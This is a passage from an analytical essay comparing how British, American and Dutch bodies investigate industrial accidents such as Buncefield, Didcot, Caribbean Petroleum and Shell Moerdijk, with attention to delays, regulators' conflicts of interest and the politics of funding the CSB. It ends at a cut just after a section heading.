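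A statutory public inquiry is the most independent of these routes. Under the Inquiries Act 2005, a minister can order an inquiry into events that have caused public concern, and sets its terms of reference. The chair can compel witnesses to attend and usually hears them in public, but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Ministers used the Act after gas from a corroded underground pipe exploded at the ICL Plastics factory in Glasgow in May 2004, killing nine people. They waited until the companies had pleaded guilty to safety offences, so the judge, Lord Gill, did not report until July 2009, when he also criticised HSE. Under earlier laws, governments held public inquiries into the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974, which killed 28 people, and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, which killed 167. The Piper Alpha disaster led the government to transfer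 offshore safety to HSE.

An accident gets outside scrutiny only if HSE or a minister decides it is warranted. The bereaved often campaign for such scrutiny but cannot require it. A smaller accident like the one at the fertiliser plant would almost certainly not qualify, even if HSE had approved the faulty arrangement.

### The case for letting the regulator investigate

HSE can act on what it finds. An inspector who learns that a type of valve leaks can prohibit its use in dangerous work the next day. HSE can also tell its inspectors to look for the same valve at every similar plant, and it can revise its own guidance. A separate board has to persuade a regulator to do these things, and the regulator may take years or refuse.

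Knowing the site also saves time. Inspectors who have visited the plant know its layout, managers and earlier problems, and the Competent Authority already has the safety report. After the accident, when the managers have lawyers, an outside investigator has to learn all this.

Having one team also avoids some of the problems of two bodies investigating the same accident. The valve needs only one chain of custody and one programme of tests, and the mechanic's workmates may not have to describe his death twice. After a death, the British system has fewer separate investigators than the Dutch one, but HSE, the police and the CPS still have to work together, and the coroner may call the same witnesses again.

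### The case against it

Employees and managers have good reason to be careful about what they tell HSE. The protection for compelled answers helps employees who fear for themselves, but not those who fear for a friend or their employer. Companies also become defensive. Get Indemnity's *Health and safety investigation*, a commercial insurance guide, advises organisations facing possible charges to put themselves in the best position to avoid prosecution, defend themselves and reduce any sentence. This is sensible advice, and a Dutch lawyer would probably say much the same about the Dutch police, but employees of a Dutch company can also speak to a safety board in confidence.

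AIChE/CCPS saw a related problem inside companies. A regulator's investigation into whether a plant followed the rules can distract the company from making a broader inquiry. Fear of liability also discourages companies from publishing what they find, so other plants with the same weakness may not hear about it until they have an accident.

HSE also has a conflict of interest. If the Competent Authority read the safety report and did not object to the single valve, a finding that the valve was an obvious danger would embarrass it. The finding might also weaken a prosecution, because the company could argue that the regulator had accepted the valve. HSE's investigators may be entirely honest about this, but the widow has no way to check.

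In transport, Britain has independent branches, rather than regulators, lead investigations into air, marine and rail accidents. None of these branches prosecutes. Lord Cullen recommended creating the rail branch in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people. Refinery investigations seem to need as much independence as railway ones, though chemical sites have far fewer major accidents to keep a permanent staff busy.

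The most common complaint, however, is that everyone else has to wait for the criminal case. The collapse at Didcot power station is the best test of that complaint.

### Eleven years at Didcot

On February 23, 2016, part of the boiler house at Didcot A, a disused coal-fired power station in Oxfordshire, collapsed while workers were preparing to demolish it. The collapse killed Michael Collings, Ken Cresswell, Christopher Huxtable and John Shaw, and injured five other people. The remaining structure was so unstable that recovering all four bodies took 201 days, according to The Construction Index's *Eight years since Didcot fatalities still nothing to report* (2024). Thames Valley Police led the investigation jointly with HSE. Investigators removed about 870 tonnes of rubble for analysis at Buxton.

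The investigation into the Didcot disaster seemed to move quickly at first. The police sent a file of evidence to the Crown Prosecution Service on December 29, 2017, and had taken 1,921 witness statements by the following month, according to Demolition News' *Charges to be brought over Didcot disaster* (2018). Nobody was charged for nearly nine more years.

During that time neither HSE nor the police published an account of why the building fell. In early 2022 an MP asked the government to make HSE publish a preliminary report, for the sake of the families and the demolition industry. The minister, Chloe Smith, replied that investigators do not provide preliminary reports as part of a criminal investigation (Parallel Parliament, *Didcot Power Station*, 2022). She added that HSE had not needed to issue a safety alert about the collapse, and that it gave the industry general demolition advice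 without mentioning Didcot.

The demolition industry had wanted more than general advice. Mark Anthony, the editor of Demolition News, told BBC News' *Didcot Power Station collapse inquiry continues five years on* (2021) that the industry had "no clue" how to avoid a repeat. Elsewhere he said that Britain had perhaps 15 power stations left to demolish, while the rest of the world had more than 1,000. In the BBC article, Joe Vendetti, an American specialist, estimated that failing to learn from Didcot could lead to up to 150 avoidable deaths worldwide over 15 to 17 years. Nobody can check that figure without knowing why the boiler house fell. The head of the demolition contractors' federation was more patient, and told The Construction Index in 2024 that the industry had to trust the process.

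To fill the gap, Coleman & Company, the contractor that employed the four men, commissioned its own investigation. It warned that a similar tragedy could happen unless the industry reviewed its practices (Prior, 2018, *Coleman warns Didcot-style disaster could happen again*). A director said it was essential to share the findings urgently and that the firm would send them to the police, HSE and the coroner (HuffPost UK, *Didcot Power Station Collapse Subject Of Manslaughter Inquiry*). Coleman is now a defendant. Other contractors needed an account from someone without a stake in the outcome, whatever the merits of Coleman's findings.

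If investigators had found an urgent danger to workers at other sites, HSE could have issued an alert without waiting for a trial. The minister's reply could mean that HSE found nothing competent demolition firms did not already know, or that it was reluctant to say anything a defence lawyer might use later. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot say whether HSE's silence put anyone in danger.

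Her general rule was too sweeping. In February 2001 a Land Rover ran off a motorway near Selby in Yorkshire and onto a railway line, causing a train crash that killed ten people. HSE published an interim report on the first days of its investigation while the police were still examining why the vehicle had left the road. The report was largely factual, but the demolition industry was asking for facts. The Buncefield board also published findings while the regulators were still considering whether to prosecute.

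A much fuller account can also be published before any charges, as happened after the fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, in June 2017. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. Two years later prosecutors were still weighing charges after a nine-year police investigation, according to Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*. Detectives said they had to study the inquiry's final report before they could complete their own files. Publishing first may therefore delay a trial, and some bereaved families would not accept that.

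### How unusual was the delay?

By December 2025, investigators of the Didcot collapse had analysed more than 6,500 exhibits, 90,000 photographs and 230,000 pieces of digital media, and had 2,839 statements from witnesses and suspects, according to *Didcot Power Station collapse investigation to conclude next year* (Haines, 2025). They already had about two-thirds of that number of statements in January 2018, less than two years after the collapse, so taking statements explains little of the later delay. Expert analysis and interviews with suspects may explain more, since both were still going on in late 2025.

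Other fatal accidents have led to charges sooner. AOL's *Company director to face charges over mill explosion which killed four* (2019) reported that prosecutors charged a company and three men in November 2019 over a July 2015 explosion that killed four people at a Cheshire wood mill. By March 2021, a prosecution was under way over the deaths of five men at a Birmingham recycling plant in July 2016, less than five months after Didcot, according to Demolition News' *Progress at last on recycling plant prosecution* (2021). Morning Star's *Five-year delay in construction deaths case angers union* described a similar wait after four men died at a Great Yarmouth engineering yard in 2011.

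The number of deaths does not determine the wait for charges. In March 2018, a pallet of bricks fell from a crane and killed a woman walking past a London building site, but the construction company was not charged until seven years later (Metropolitan Police, *Building company and four men charged with causing death of woman*). The quickest example, which involved only health and safety offences, followed a supervisor's death at the Hinkley Point C nuclear construction site in November 2022. The Office for Nuclear Regulation announced the prosecution in July 2025 (*Three companies to be prosecuted following fatality at nuclear construction site*, 2025). This fits the suspicion that manslaughter investigations cause much of the delay, although a single case cannot establish it.

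These cases made the news, so they may not be typical. Didcot took more than twice as long as most of them, and it would be unfair to judge the British system by its slowest investigation. But even in the ordinary cases, other companies waited four or five years for an explanation, while recent CSB reports and large Dutch investigations took roughly 12 to 18 months. American and Dutch prosecutors can be slow too, but safety reports in those countries do not have to wait for them.

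On December 1, 2026, the CPS announced charges against two companies and five men over the Didcot collapse. The companies are charged with corporate manslaughter and safety offences, and the charges against the men include gross negligence manslaughter and safety offences (Yakutina, *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges*). Frank Ferguson, who heads the CPS division responsible, attributed the time taken to the scale of the investigation and the need to assess all the material thoroughly (Inquisitr, *Didcot Power Station collapse*, 2026). He also warned against publishing anything that could prejudice the case, so an official account of the cause is unlikely before the trial.

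*Decade wait for answers to power station collapse* (Gudge, 2026) reports that Anthony has also started a petition for a public inquiry into the delay. The inquests still depend on the criminal case, which is due to have its first hearing at Westminster Magistrates' Court on February 25, 2027, just over eleven years after the four men died.

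## What did each system produce after a major explosion?

Britain handled the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot very differently from the collapse at Didcot. Investigators published their first findings after just over ten weeks, and the criminal courts finished within five years. Buncefield also allows an unusually close comparison with the United States, because the CSB investigated an almost identical accident at the Caribbean Petroleum depot in Puerto Rico in October 2009. In both places a petrol tank overflowed in the dark and the vapour exploded. The Dutch case, an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in June 2014, was a different kind of accident. It can show how the Dutch Safety Board works, but not how the Board would have handled an overflowing tank.

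### How an overfilled tank explodes

Buncefield, in Hemel Hempstead north of London, was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the country. On the evening of Saturday, December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. Supervisors in the control room followed the level on a screen connected to a gauge in the tank. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, according to *Buncefield*, the 2011 report on underlying causes by the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency). The screen showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms depended on the same gauge, so they did not sound, and the supervisors were used to waiting for an alarm before they acted.

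The tank had a second safeguard, a switch near the top that worked independently of the gauge and should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves. The switch had a test lever and stopped working if the lever dropped below the horizontal. A padlock was meant to hold the lever in place, but the contractor that installed the switch left it off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering.

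Petrol began spilling from vents in the tank roof at about 5:37 a.m. It poured down the side and broke up as it fell, which made it evaporate quickly. The evaporating petrol chilled the damp air, and security cameras recorded a white mist about a metre deep flowing away from the tank. With almost no wind to disperse it, the mist spread across the depot and into the car parks of the industrial estate next door until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers waiting to load noticed it and told the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by then.

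The explosion injured 43 people, none of them seriously, and killed nobody. About 16,500 people worked on the industrial estate, but few were there before dawn on a Sunday. The fire lasted five days, and the Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) puts the cost at more than £1 billion, the highest of any industrial accident in Britain. The blast was also far more violent than anyone had expected from petrol vapour in the open air, so investigators had to explain its force as well as the failure of a gauge.

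### A board with three regulators on it

On December 20, HSE announced that a board with an independent chair would oversee the investigation. The Health and Safety Commission, which then supervised HSE, appointed the board's six members in January 2006. Lord Newton of Braintree, a former cabinet minister, chaired it. Two members were outside experts, one in fire safety and the other in occupational and environmental medicine. The other three were senior regulators, two from HSE and one from the Environment Agency.

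Taf Powell, one of the board's HSE members, managed the investigation, so he helped supervise his own work. HSE also provided the board's legal adviser. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Incident 11 December 2005* (2008) shows these roles in an organisation chart. The UK government still considered that the independent chair and members satisfied the need for an independent investigation of the regulators' role. That seems generous, given that people from the two regulators held half the seats and ran the investigation.

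The arrangement did let the work start quickly, because HSE already had inspectors, engineers and a laboratory. By December 16, almost four weeks before the board existed, HSE had ordered the operators of the two worst-damaged sites to leave them undisturbed. Specialists later copied the control room's damaged computer disks, which held the gauge's recorded readings.

The board's main contribution was to get information published early. Powell's first progress report, on February 21, 2006, described a cloud of petrol vapour or something similar but did not explain how the fuel had escaped. He said he was not yet sure, and that a wrong guess might lead other depots to make useless repairs. The second, in April, dealt mainly with pollution. The third, on May 9, identified Tank 912, gave a timeline of the overflow, and said the automatic shut-off had apparently failed.

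Other depots therefore had the essential facts within five months, while the regulators were still deciding whether to prosecute. Powell also sent HSE and the Environment Agency three letters of advice on urgent matters, and by April inspectors were checking other depots for the problems he had found.

The board published an initial report in July 2006, then 25 recommendations on the design and operation of fuel depots in March 2007. It added 32 on emergency planning and recovery, judging by the numbering in the UK government's *The Buncefield Investigation*, and others on the science of the explosion and on building near dangerous sites. Because the board published these sets separately, depot operators could learn how to protect their tanks before it had decided how far away new houses should be.

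The board met more than 30 times, and its members also met local businesses and residents whose houses were damaged. It published its final report and closed on December 11, 2008, the third anniversary of the explosion. The report brought together the board's 78 recommendations, according to the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *The Buncefield Investigation Board publishes its final report and announces the end* (2008). HSE and the Environment Agency had announced criminal proceedings ten days earlier. Lord Newton said that the board had not been appointed to make or influence the decision to prosecute, but that the decision was one more reason to finish.

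### What had to wait for the trial

In its final report, the board could explain how the tank overflowed, but legal constraints prevented it from publishing much of what investigators knew about why the depot had tolerated such poor equipment. Many of its recommendations rested on that information, so readers had to trust that there were good reasons for them.

The criminal case ended on July 16, 2010, when a judge at St Albans Crown Court sentenced five companies. Total UK, which ran the Hertfordshire Oil Storage site where the tank stood, pleaded guilty to two safety offences and one pollution offence.

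| Company | Role at Buncefield | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Total UK | Ran the site from day to day | £2.6 million |
| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legal operator, owned by Total and Chevron | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran the neighbouring tank farm | £300,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch and maintained the gauge | £1,000 |
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | £1,000 |

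The companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*, so the costs were higher than the fines. The judge remarked that the failings had more to do with slackness and complacency than with cutting costs.

The regulators published their report on the underlying causes in February 2011, seven months after the sentencing and more than five years after the explosion. In a covering message in *Competent Authority publishes Buncefield*, MacDonald (2011), chair of the group that managed the Competent Authority, attributed the delay to the criminal proceedings.

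The report describes a badly run control room. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not always record the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. The contractor came out repeatedly without finding the cause. A single screen showed the tank displays in a stack, with only one fully visible at a time. On the night of the explosion, the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back.

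The supervisors also had little control over what came into the depot. Other sites controlled two of its three pipelines, and shortly before the explosion the flow into Tank 912 rose from about 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. Their screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for seven days in a row, and had brought in an alarm clock to remind them when tanks were nearly full. They had resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost overtime pay.

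Senior managers had little involvement in this. Hertfordshire Oil Storage had directors but no employees, and its board met twice a year. A contractor wrote the safety report that the company had to send to the regulators, and the directors never examined it. The report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody held one when the contractor fitted the new switch in 2004.

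Publishing these root causes five years late was a real loss, though it is hard to say how large. The COMAH Competent Authority wrote that the report contained no new learning about preventing major accidents, only principles that the industry already knew. The board's terms of reference also required investigators to pass on safety information without delay, and in 2006 HSE alerted other sites to the problem with the switch. But until 2011 the industry lacked the full story of how a site with safety manuals, audits and the backing of two large oil companies had come to rely on an alarm clock. A manager is more likely to recognise his own control room in that story than in a recommendation to improve leadership.

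### Who examined the regulators?

The Hertfordshire Oil Storage site at Buncefield had to submit its safety report by July 2003. When the explosion happened more than two years later, HSE and the Environment Agency had not finished assessing the report, though they had already completed the process for the neighbouring BP and British Pipeline Agency sites. An outside investigator would want to know why the regulators had not finished this assessment, and whether finishing it would have exposed the faults in the control room.

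When the board examined the regulators' role, each regulator first reviewed itself, with one of its own staff in charge, and the board's independent members then scrutinised the results. The board had completed a review of the regulators' policies and procedures by the end of 2008 but did not include it in its published final report.

In May 2011 the lawyer Roy Tozer told a safety conference that the review was 77 pages long, made 38 recommendations and was still secret (SHP, *SHE11*, 2011). Defence lawyers had received it for the trial, where some recommendations were read out, but they were not allowed to publish it. Tozer had represented Total throughout the investigation, so he had an obvious interest in drawing attention to the regulators. He said he was not excusing his former client. His complaint was fair whatever his motives, because people living near other depots needed to know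 about weak inspection as much as about a missing padlock.

HSE now lists a report by the board on its policies and procedures among the documents available from the National Archives. But the regulators' detailed 2011 account of what the companies had done wrong had no chapter on the regulators' own work. The foreword merely mentioned that the Competent Authority had improved its approach. Lord Newton's board had made the investigation much more open, but it had not presented the regulators' conduct to the public in the same way as the companies'.

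### The same accident in Puerto Rico

Just after midnight on October 23, 2009, a tank at the Caribbean Petroleum depot in Bayamón, near San Juan, overflowed while a ship was unloading petrol. As at Buncefield, petrol sprayed from the vents and formed a low cloud. It covered 107 acres, roughly four times the area of the Buncefield cloud. The explosion injured three people and damaged about 300 homes and businesses. Petroleum leaked into the soil, waterways and wetlands around the depot, according to The Synergist's *CSB Finds Regulatory Gaps in Safety Oversight of Petroleum Storage Facilities* (2016).

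The CSB found that the company had not properly maintained the level gauges on its tanks, and that they often malfunctioned (Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Caribbean Petroleum explosion, makes recommendations*). The tank in Puerto Rico also had no independent safeguard against overfilling, whereas Tank 912 at Buncefield at least had an independent switch, although it failed.

The CSB then asked why the law had allowed this. The cover of its *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) lists three gaps in regulation. Depots did not have to assess their risks in light of how close people lived, follow generally accepted good engineering practice, or have a second, independent means of preventing an overflow. OSHA's main process safety rule exempted flammable liquids kept in unpressurised tanks, which is how depots store petrol. The CSB recommended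 that OSHA and the EPA require automatic overfill protection.

An enforcement investigator might have found that the missing backup alarm broke no rule, as with the fertiliser plant's single valve. Britain's broad general duty on employers partly fills such gaps, which is how prosecutors could get companies convicted over a padlock that no regulation mentions. American investigators had more reason to examine the rules themselves.

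The British investigation of Buncefield strengthened the CSB's case about the explosion in Puerto Rico. It had shown how petrol falling from a full tank can form a huge cloud, and that the cloud can explode with great force even in the open, so nobody could reasonably call the later explosion unforeseeable. The British findings also supported the demand for a safeguard that works when the ordinary gauge fails.

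The CSB's investigation was very slow. Within about a month, its investigators had told the public that a tank had probably overflowed and that the tank's monitoring system had not been working properly. But the agency did not release a draft report until June 11, 2015 (CSB, 2015), and its board members approved the final version at a public meeting in Washington on October 21, two days short of six years after the explosion. No criminal trial delayed the report, whereas Lord Newton's board had to work around a prosecution and still finished in half the time. Even the delayed British report on underlying causes appeared sooner after its accident.

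Part of the explanation is probably that the CSB had too much to do. In 2010 its small staff took on the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, a far larger case. The agency also had leadership problems, and its chairperson resigned in March 2015 after members of Congress criticised how he ran it. HSE, by contrast, had thousands of employees and could move people onto Buncefield without halting its other investigations.

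The public could at least see how the CSB reached its decision. At the October meeting, staff presented their findings on the company and the regulators, and the members then voted. The agency published a transcript, *Business Meeting / CAPECO Presentation and Vote* (2015), so residents could read the criticism of OSHA and the EPA as well as that of Caribbean Petroleum. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2010, so the findings on federal rules mattered more to the rest of the industry than any advice to the depot's former managers.

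### A different explosion at Moerdijk

Late on June 3, 2014, explosions wrecked part of Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, a port south of Rotterdam, and injured two people. The unit made styrene and propylene oxide, which manufacturers use in plastics. Workers were restarting the unit after maintenance and warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid. Shell believed ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst in the reactor, but it did, and the heat and pressure rose until the reactor burst.

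The Dutch Safety Board published its report in July 2015, between 13 and 14 months after the explosions. It traced Shell's belief back to the 1970s, when the company tested the combination and found it safe. The catalyst's composition had since changed, but Shell had not repeated the tests. The Board also found that the company had missed chances to learn from earlier incidents. On the night of the explosions, the operators struggled with unstable flows in the reactor and did not know that these could start a dangerous reaction.

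The Board asked why a large company with its own chemists had kept relying on a test that no longer applied. Other companies can ask themselves the same question, even if they have never used ethylbenzene. An investigation that stopped at the operators would have concluded only that they had warmed the reactor too fast.

The Board also examined how the authorities had licensed and inspected the plant and how they had handled the emergency, but it mainly criticised Shell. That judgement is defensible, because Dutch inspectors of major hazard sites mostly check whether a company's safety management system works, and they would have needed detailed knowledge of one reactor to notice an outdated assumption about its catalyst. The judgement is also more credible because the Board had no part in those inspections.

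Prosecutors ran a separate case against Shell, which ended in a fine several years after the explosions. People could learn why the reactor burst without waiting for the prosecution, and the Board could publish its findings on Shell's management before any trial. British regulators held back their findings on management after Buncefield.

### The three investigations side by side

| | Buncefield | Caribbean Petroleum | Shell Moerdijk |
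|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | HSE and the Environment Agency, under a temporary board | CSB | Dutch Safety Board |
| Months to first public facts | 2; cause of the overflow after 5 | About 1 | Unclear |
| Months to final report | 36; underlying causes after 62 | 72 | 13 to 14 |
| Months to criminal judgment | 55 | No criminal judgment known | Several years |
| Who examined the regulators | The regulators themselves, then the temporary board | CSB | Dutch Safety Board |
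| Where the findings on regulators appeared | In a separate review, unpublished in May 2011 | In the main report | In the main report |

The last two rows of the table match the differences between the designs most closely. The CSB and the Dutch Safety Board could investigate a regulator's conduct as they would any other organisation's, and they published those findings with the rest. At Buncefield, the regulators investigated the companies, reviewed their own conduct and prepared the prosecution. An able chair with two independent colleagues could only partly make up for this overlap of roles.

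The figures on speed are much weaker evidence, because Caribbean Petroleum was exceptionally slow by the CSB's recent standards and Moerdijk was somewhat quicker than the Dutch Board's recent large investigations. Buncefield shows what HSE can publish when someone outside the organisation presses it to, but most British accident investigations don't have an independent chair, as Buncefield did in Lord Newton.

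The accidents also required different work from investigators. Shell was a large, solvent company that could supply decades of technical records, while Caribbean Petroleum went bankrupt within a year. The Buncefield board had to explain an explosion that surprised the experts, and much of that work had already been done in Britain when the CSB faced the same question. With one accident for each country, nobody can separate the effect of the institution from those of money, staffing and luck.

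The comparison also cannot show which investigation prevented more accidents. The Buncefield board published recommendations on protecting tanks from overfilling in March 2007, and the tank in Puerto Rico overflowed more than two and a half years later.

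## Who is free to criticise companies, regulators and government?

An investigation body can be independent of one interested party and not of another. The Buncefield board could criticise Total freely, but half its members came from the two regulators whose work it also had to judge. The four parties that matter here are the company that had the accident, the regulator that inspected it, the ministers or president who control money and appointments, and the prosecutors who may bring charges.

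After the death at the fertiliser plant, each party might hope for a different report. The company would want it to say that the supervisor was careless. The regulator would prefer it to say that managers hid the leaking valve, since no inspector could then have found it. A minister who had cut the inspection budget would want the report to leave out the cut. Prosecutors would want investigators to hand over what they learn and publish nothing before the trial.

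| Protection from | CSB | Dutch Safety Board | HSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Can compel evidence; no industry funding | Can compel evidence; mainly government funding | Can compel evidence; charges companies for some of its work |
| The regulator | EPA and the Labor Department may not direct it or review its reports | Separate from the inspectorates | None, because HSE is the regulator |
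| Ministers or the president | Removal of members only for cause; budget requests go to Congress without prior approval | Dismissal of members only for unfitness, incompetence or a serious personal reason | Ministers may direct it, but not on enforcement in a particular case |
| Prosecutors | Findings barred from damages suits, but regulators can see its records | Statements and files barred from criminal, civil and disciplinary cases | None in England and Wales, where HSE prosecutes |

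These are the rules on paper, and some have held up much better than others.

### Companies

All three bodies readily criticise companies. The CSB's latest example is Nippon Dynawave, where a storage tank ruptured at the company's paper mill in Longview, Washington, on May 26, 2026. The rupture released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot, caustic liquid used in making paper, and killed 11 workers.

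Three months later the CSB published its findings on the tank, as PaperAge reported in *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026). In July 2025 an inspection contractor had found that large parts of the steel shell were thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor called the tank "not fit for continued service" unless the company repaired it. Inspections in October 2025 and February 2026 also found the shell too thin, but the mill kept using the tank. The CSB released these findings while the state regulator was still deciding on penalties, which suggests that the CSB is not soft on industry.

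The remaining risk comes mostly from the investigators' backgrounds. Many CSB investigators used to work in the chemical industry, and most of the Dutch Board's associate members have other jobs. An engineer who has spent 20 years at ammonia plants may think relying on a single valve is normal. HSE has the opposite problem. It can bill a company for its inspectors' time when they find a serious enough breach, so it has a financial reason to find one.

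### Regulators and Piper Alpha

Britain learned the danger of giving a regulator conflicting duties from the fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental Petroleum. On July 6, 1988, maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. Another pump failed that evening, and the night shift, who did not know the valve was missing, started the pump under repair. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded, and gas from pipelines connected to other platforms fed the fire.

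The Department of Energy regulated safety on the platform. It also licensed oil companies and promoted production, so a strict safety inspector could make work harder for colleagues in the same department. In 1980 an official committee had reviewed this arrangement and recommended keeping it. Two trade union members dissented and wanted HSE to take charge of safety.

One of the department's inspectors had visited Piper Alpha the month before the disaster. A worker's death there in 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in the permit system and shift handovers that later contributed to the disaster. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, described the department's inspections as "superficial to the point of being of little use" and criticised it for employing too few inspectors.

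The department's own director of safety had run the first technical investigation. He may have done it well, but a full account had to include the failings of the department he helped to lead. Cullen, who was independent of the department, reported in November 1990. In April 1991 the government followed his advice and moved offshore safety to HSE.

This removed the conflict between producing oil and protecting workers, but HSE still had to investigate accidents on platforms that it had inspected.

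When Congress designed the CSB, the US Senate also worried that agencies that both write rules and investigate accidents would not "be quick to acknowledge that existing requirements were insufficient", according to the legislative history quoted in AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025).

The CSB has criticised regulators even when its own future was in doubt. In February 2026 EPA proposed to rescind or amend parts of its rule on preventing accidents at chemical sites. The CSB's two members wrote to EPA on May 5 that the proposal was "a significant step backward", as reported in Safety+Health's *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*. HSE would find it much harder to criticise a British rule in this way, because it drafts the rules itself.

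### Can an outside chair solve the problem?

Defenders of the British system can point to Cullen, who publicly criticised the Energy Secretary's department even though the Energy Secretary had appointed him. He had no career in the department to protect, and he heard evidence in public. Lord Gill, another judge, later criticised HSE over the Glasgow factory explosion. If Britain can appoint people like them after the worst accidents, it may not need to pay for a permanent board that has little to do in quiet years.

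This argument is convincing for disasters as large as Piper Alpha, when ministers can hardly refuse an inquiry, but weaker for a single death at a fertiliser plant. Nobody will think of appointing an outsider until someone suspects that the regulator made a mistake, and the regulator has most of the evidence. A permanent board can discover such a mistake during an ordinary investigation.

A chair's freedom to criticise also depends on what the chair controls. Cullen and Lord Newton were both respected outsiders, but only Cullen could make the regulator's failings public as a normal part of his work. He ran a public inquiry with its own hearings and lawyers. Newton relied on HSE's investigators at Buncefield, and his board's review of the regulators was still unpublished years later.

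### Prosecutors

HSE cannot be independent of prosecutors in England and Wales because it employs some of them. One result was that officials stayed silent about Didcot for a long time.

The Dutch Safety Board has the best protection, because courts cannot use what witnesses tell it. The CSB's protection is weaker. Its statute, reproduced in *Legislative Authority*, requires the information it obtains to be available to EPA, the Labor Department, Congress and the public, except for trade secrets. The statute also bars the use of CSB findings in suits for damages, but the section does not mention criminal trials.

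An American mechanic therefore has more reason than a Dutch one to worry about how his statements will be used, though he can refuse to incriminate himself. However, the CSB does not need a prosecutor's permission to publish, as its Longview update showed.

### Six attempts to close the CSB

The CSB's statute protects it from the president about as well as a statute can. The president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No official may require the board to submit its reports or budget requests for approval before Congress sees them. Even so, President Trump has proposed abolishing the agency in all six of his budget requests since 2017, most recently for fiscal year 2027.

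The board openly resisted the first attempt to close it, when the White House requested $9.4 million for fiscal year 2018 to shut it down in an orderly way. In its *FY 2018 Budget Justification*, the CSB told Congress that it disagreed and used what it called its "bypass budget authority" to ask for $11.629 million to carry on working.

It did not do this in 2025 or 2026. The budget document it published for fiscal year 2026 made the case for closing the agency, on the grounds that the CSB "duplicates substantial capabilities" at EPA and OSHA and produces "unprompted studies" of the chemical industry. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* has a single page of text, which repeats the president's proposal of $0.

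A blogger at Chemical Facility Security News (2025) argued that the 2026 document did not meet the board's legal duty to submit its own request, and suspected that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had written it. The legal argument seems overstated, because the statute bars officials from requiring approval of the board's request but does not clearly require the board to contradict the president.

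The change still matters because the board's right to dissent is of little use if the board stops exercising it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the members came under pressure or decided that a formal protest would do more harm than good. Chairperson Steve Owens did defend the agency in a video in June 2025, saying it "more than pays for itself" by preventing serious accidents.

### Does the CSB duplicate EPA and OSHA?

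The White House has made much the same argument for years. A budget page headed *Elimination* (2020) described the CSB's work as "largely duplicative" of other agencies' efforts. The 2025 document added that the CSB's function "should reside within agencies that have authorities to issue regulations".

This argument has some merit. It resembles the argument for HSE's model, in which the people who find a dangerous valve can also ban it. The Longview investigation supports it too, because the regulator was quick and thorough. Washington's Department of Labor & Industries, which enforces workplace safety in the state, announced its results on November 20, six months after the rupture. PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026) reprints the department's account.

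The state's investigators interviewed more than 70 witnesses and reviewed more than 40,000 documents. They cited the company for 75 violations and imposed penalties of about $9.18 million, by far the largest workplace safety fine in the state's history. They found that the company had known for months that the tank's walls were dangerously thin, and that there were serious problems with other tanks and with emergency planning. These findings explain much about why 11 people died. The CSB has not yet finished its own report.

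But the state was looking for violations of its rules. The CSB can also ask whether the rules were good enough, whether an inspection contractor who finds such a tank should have to warn the authorities, and whether state inspectors could have caught the problem earlier. The department that employs those inspectors is poorly placed to answer the last question.

The CSB blamed a fatal 2010 leak at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, on poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance (The Vindicator, *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, 2026). John Bresland, a former CSB chairperson, argued that closing the board would remove the one agency designed to learn and publish the deeper lessons (Dake, *Longview implosion prompts Rep. Gluesenkamp Perez to fight for chemical safety board's funding*, 2026).

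The chemical industry has also called the board's reports a valuable resource, according to Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration*. Its view is more persuasive than Bresland's, since he is hardly neutral and the board criticises chemical companies.

EPA and OSHA could in principle hire root-cause investigators and give them some freedom. But the White House's 2027 budget would cut EPA's funding by 52 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service, so EPA seems unlikely to have the staff for the extra work.

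After the Longview disaster, the White House budget office raised a second objection to the CSB, calling it "an unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's right to oversee the executive branch (Sherwood, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, 2026). This objection would apply even if the CSB duplicated no other agency's work. If courts accepted it, they would probably strike down the limits on removing board members, and no new federal investigation board could offer its members much protection from the president either.

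### Congress keeps paying

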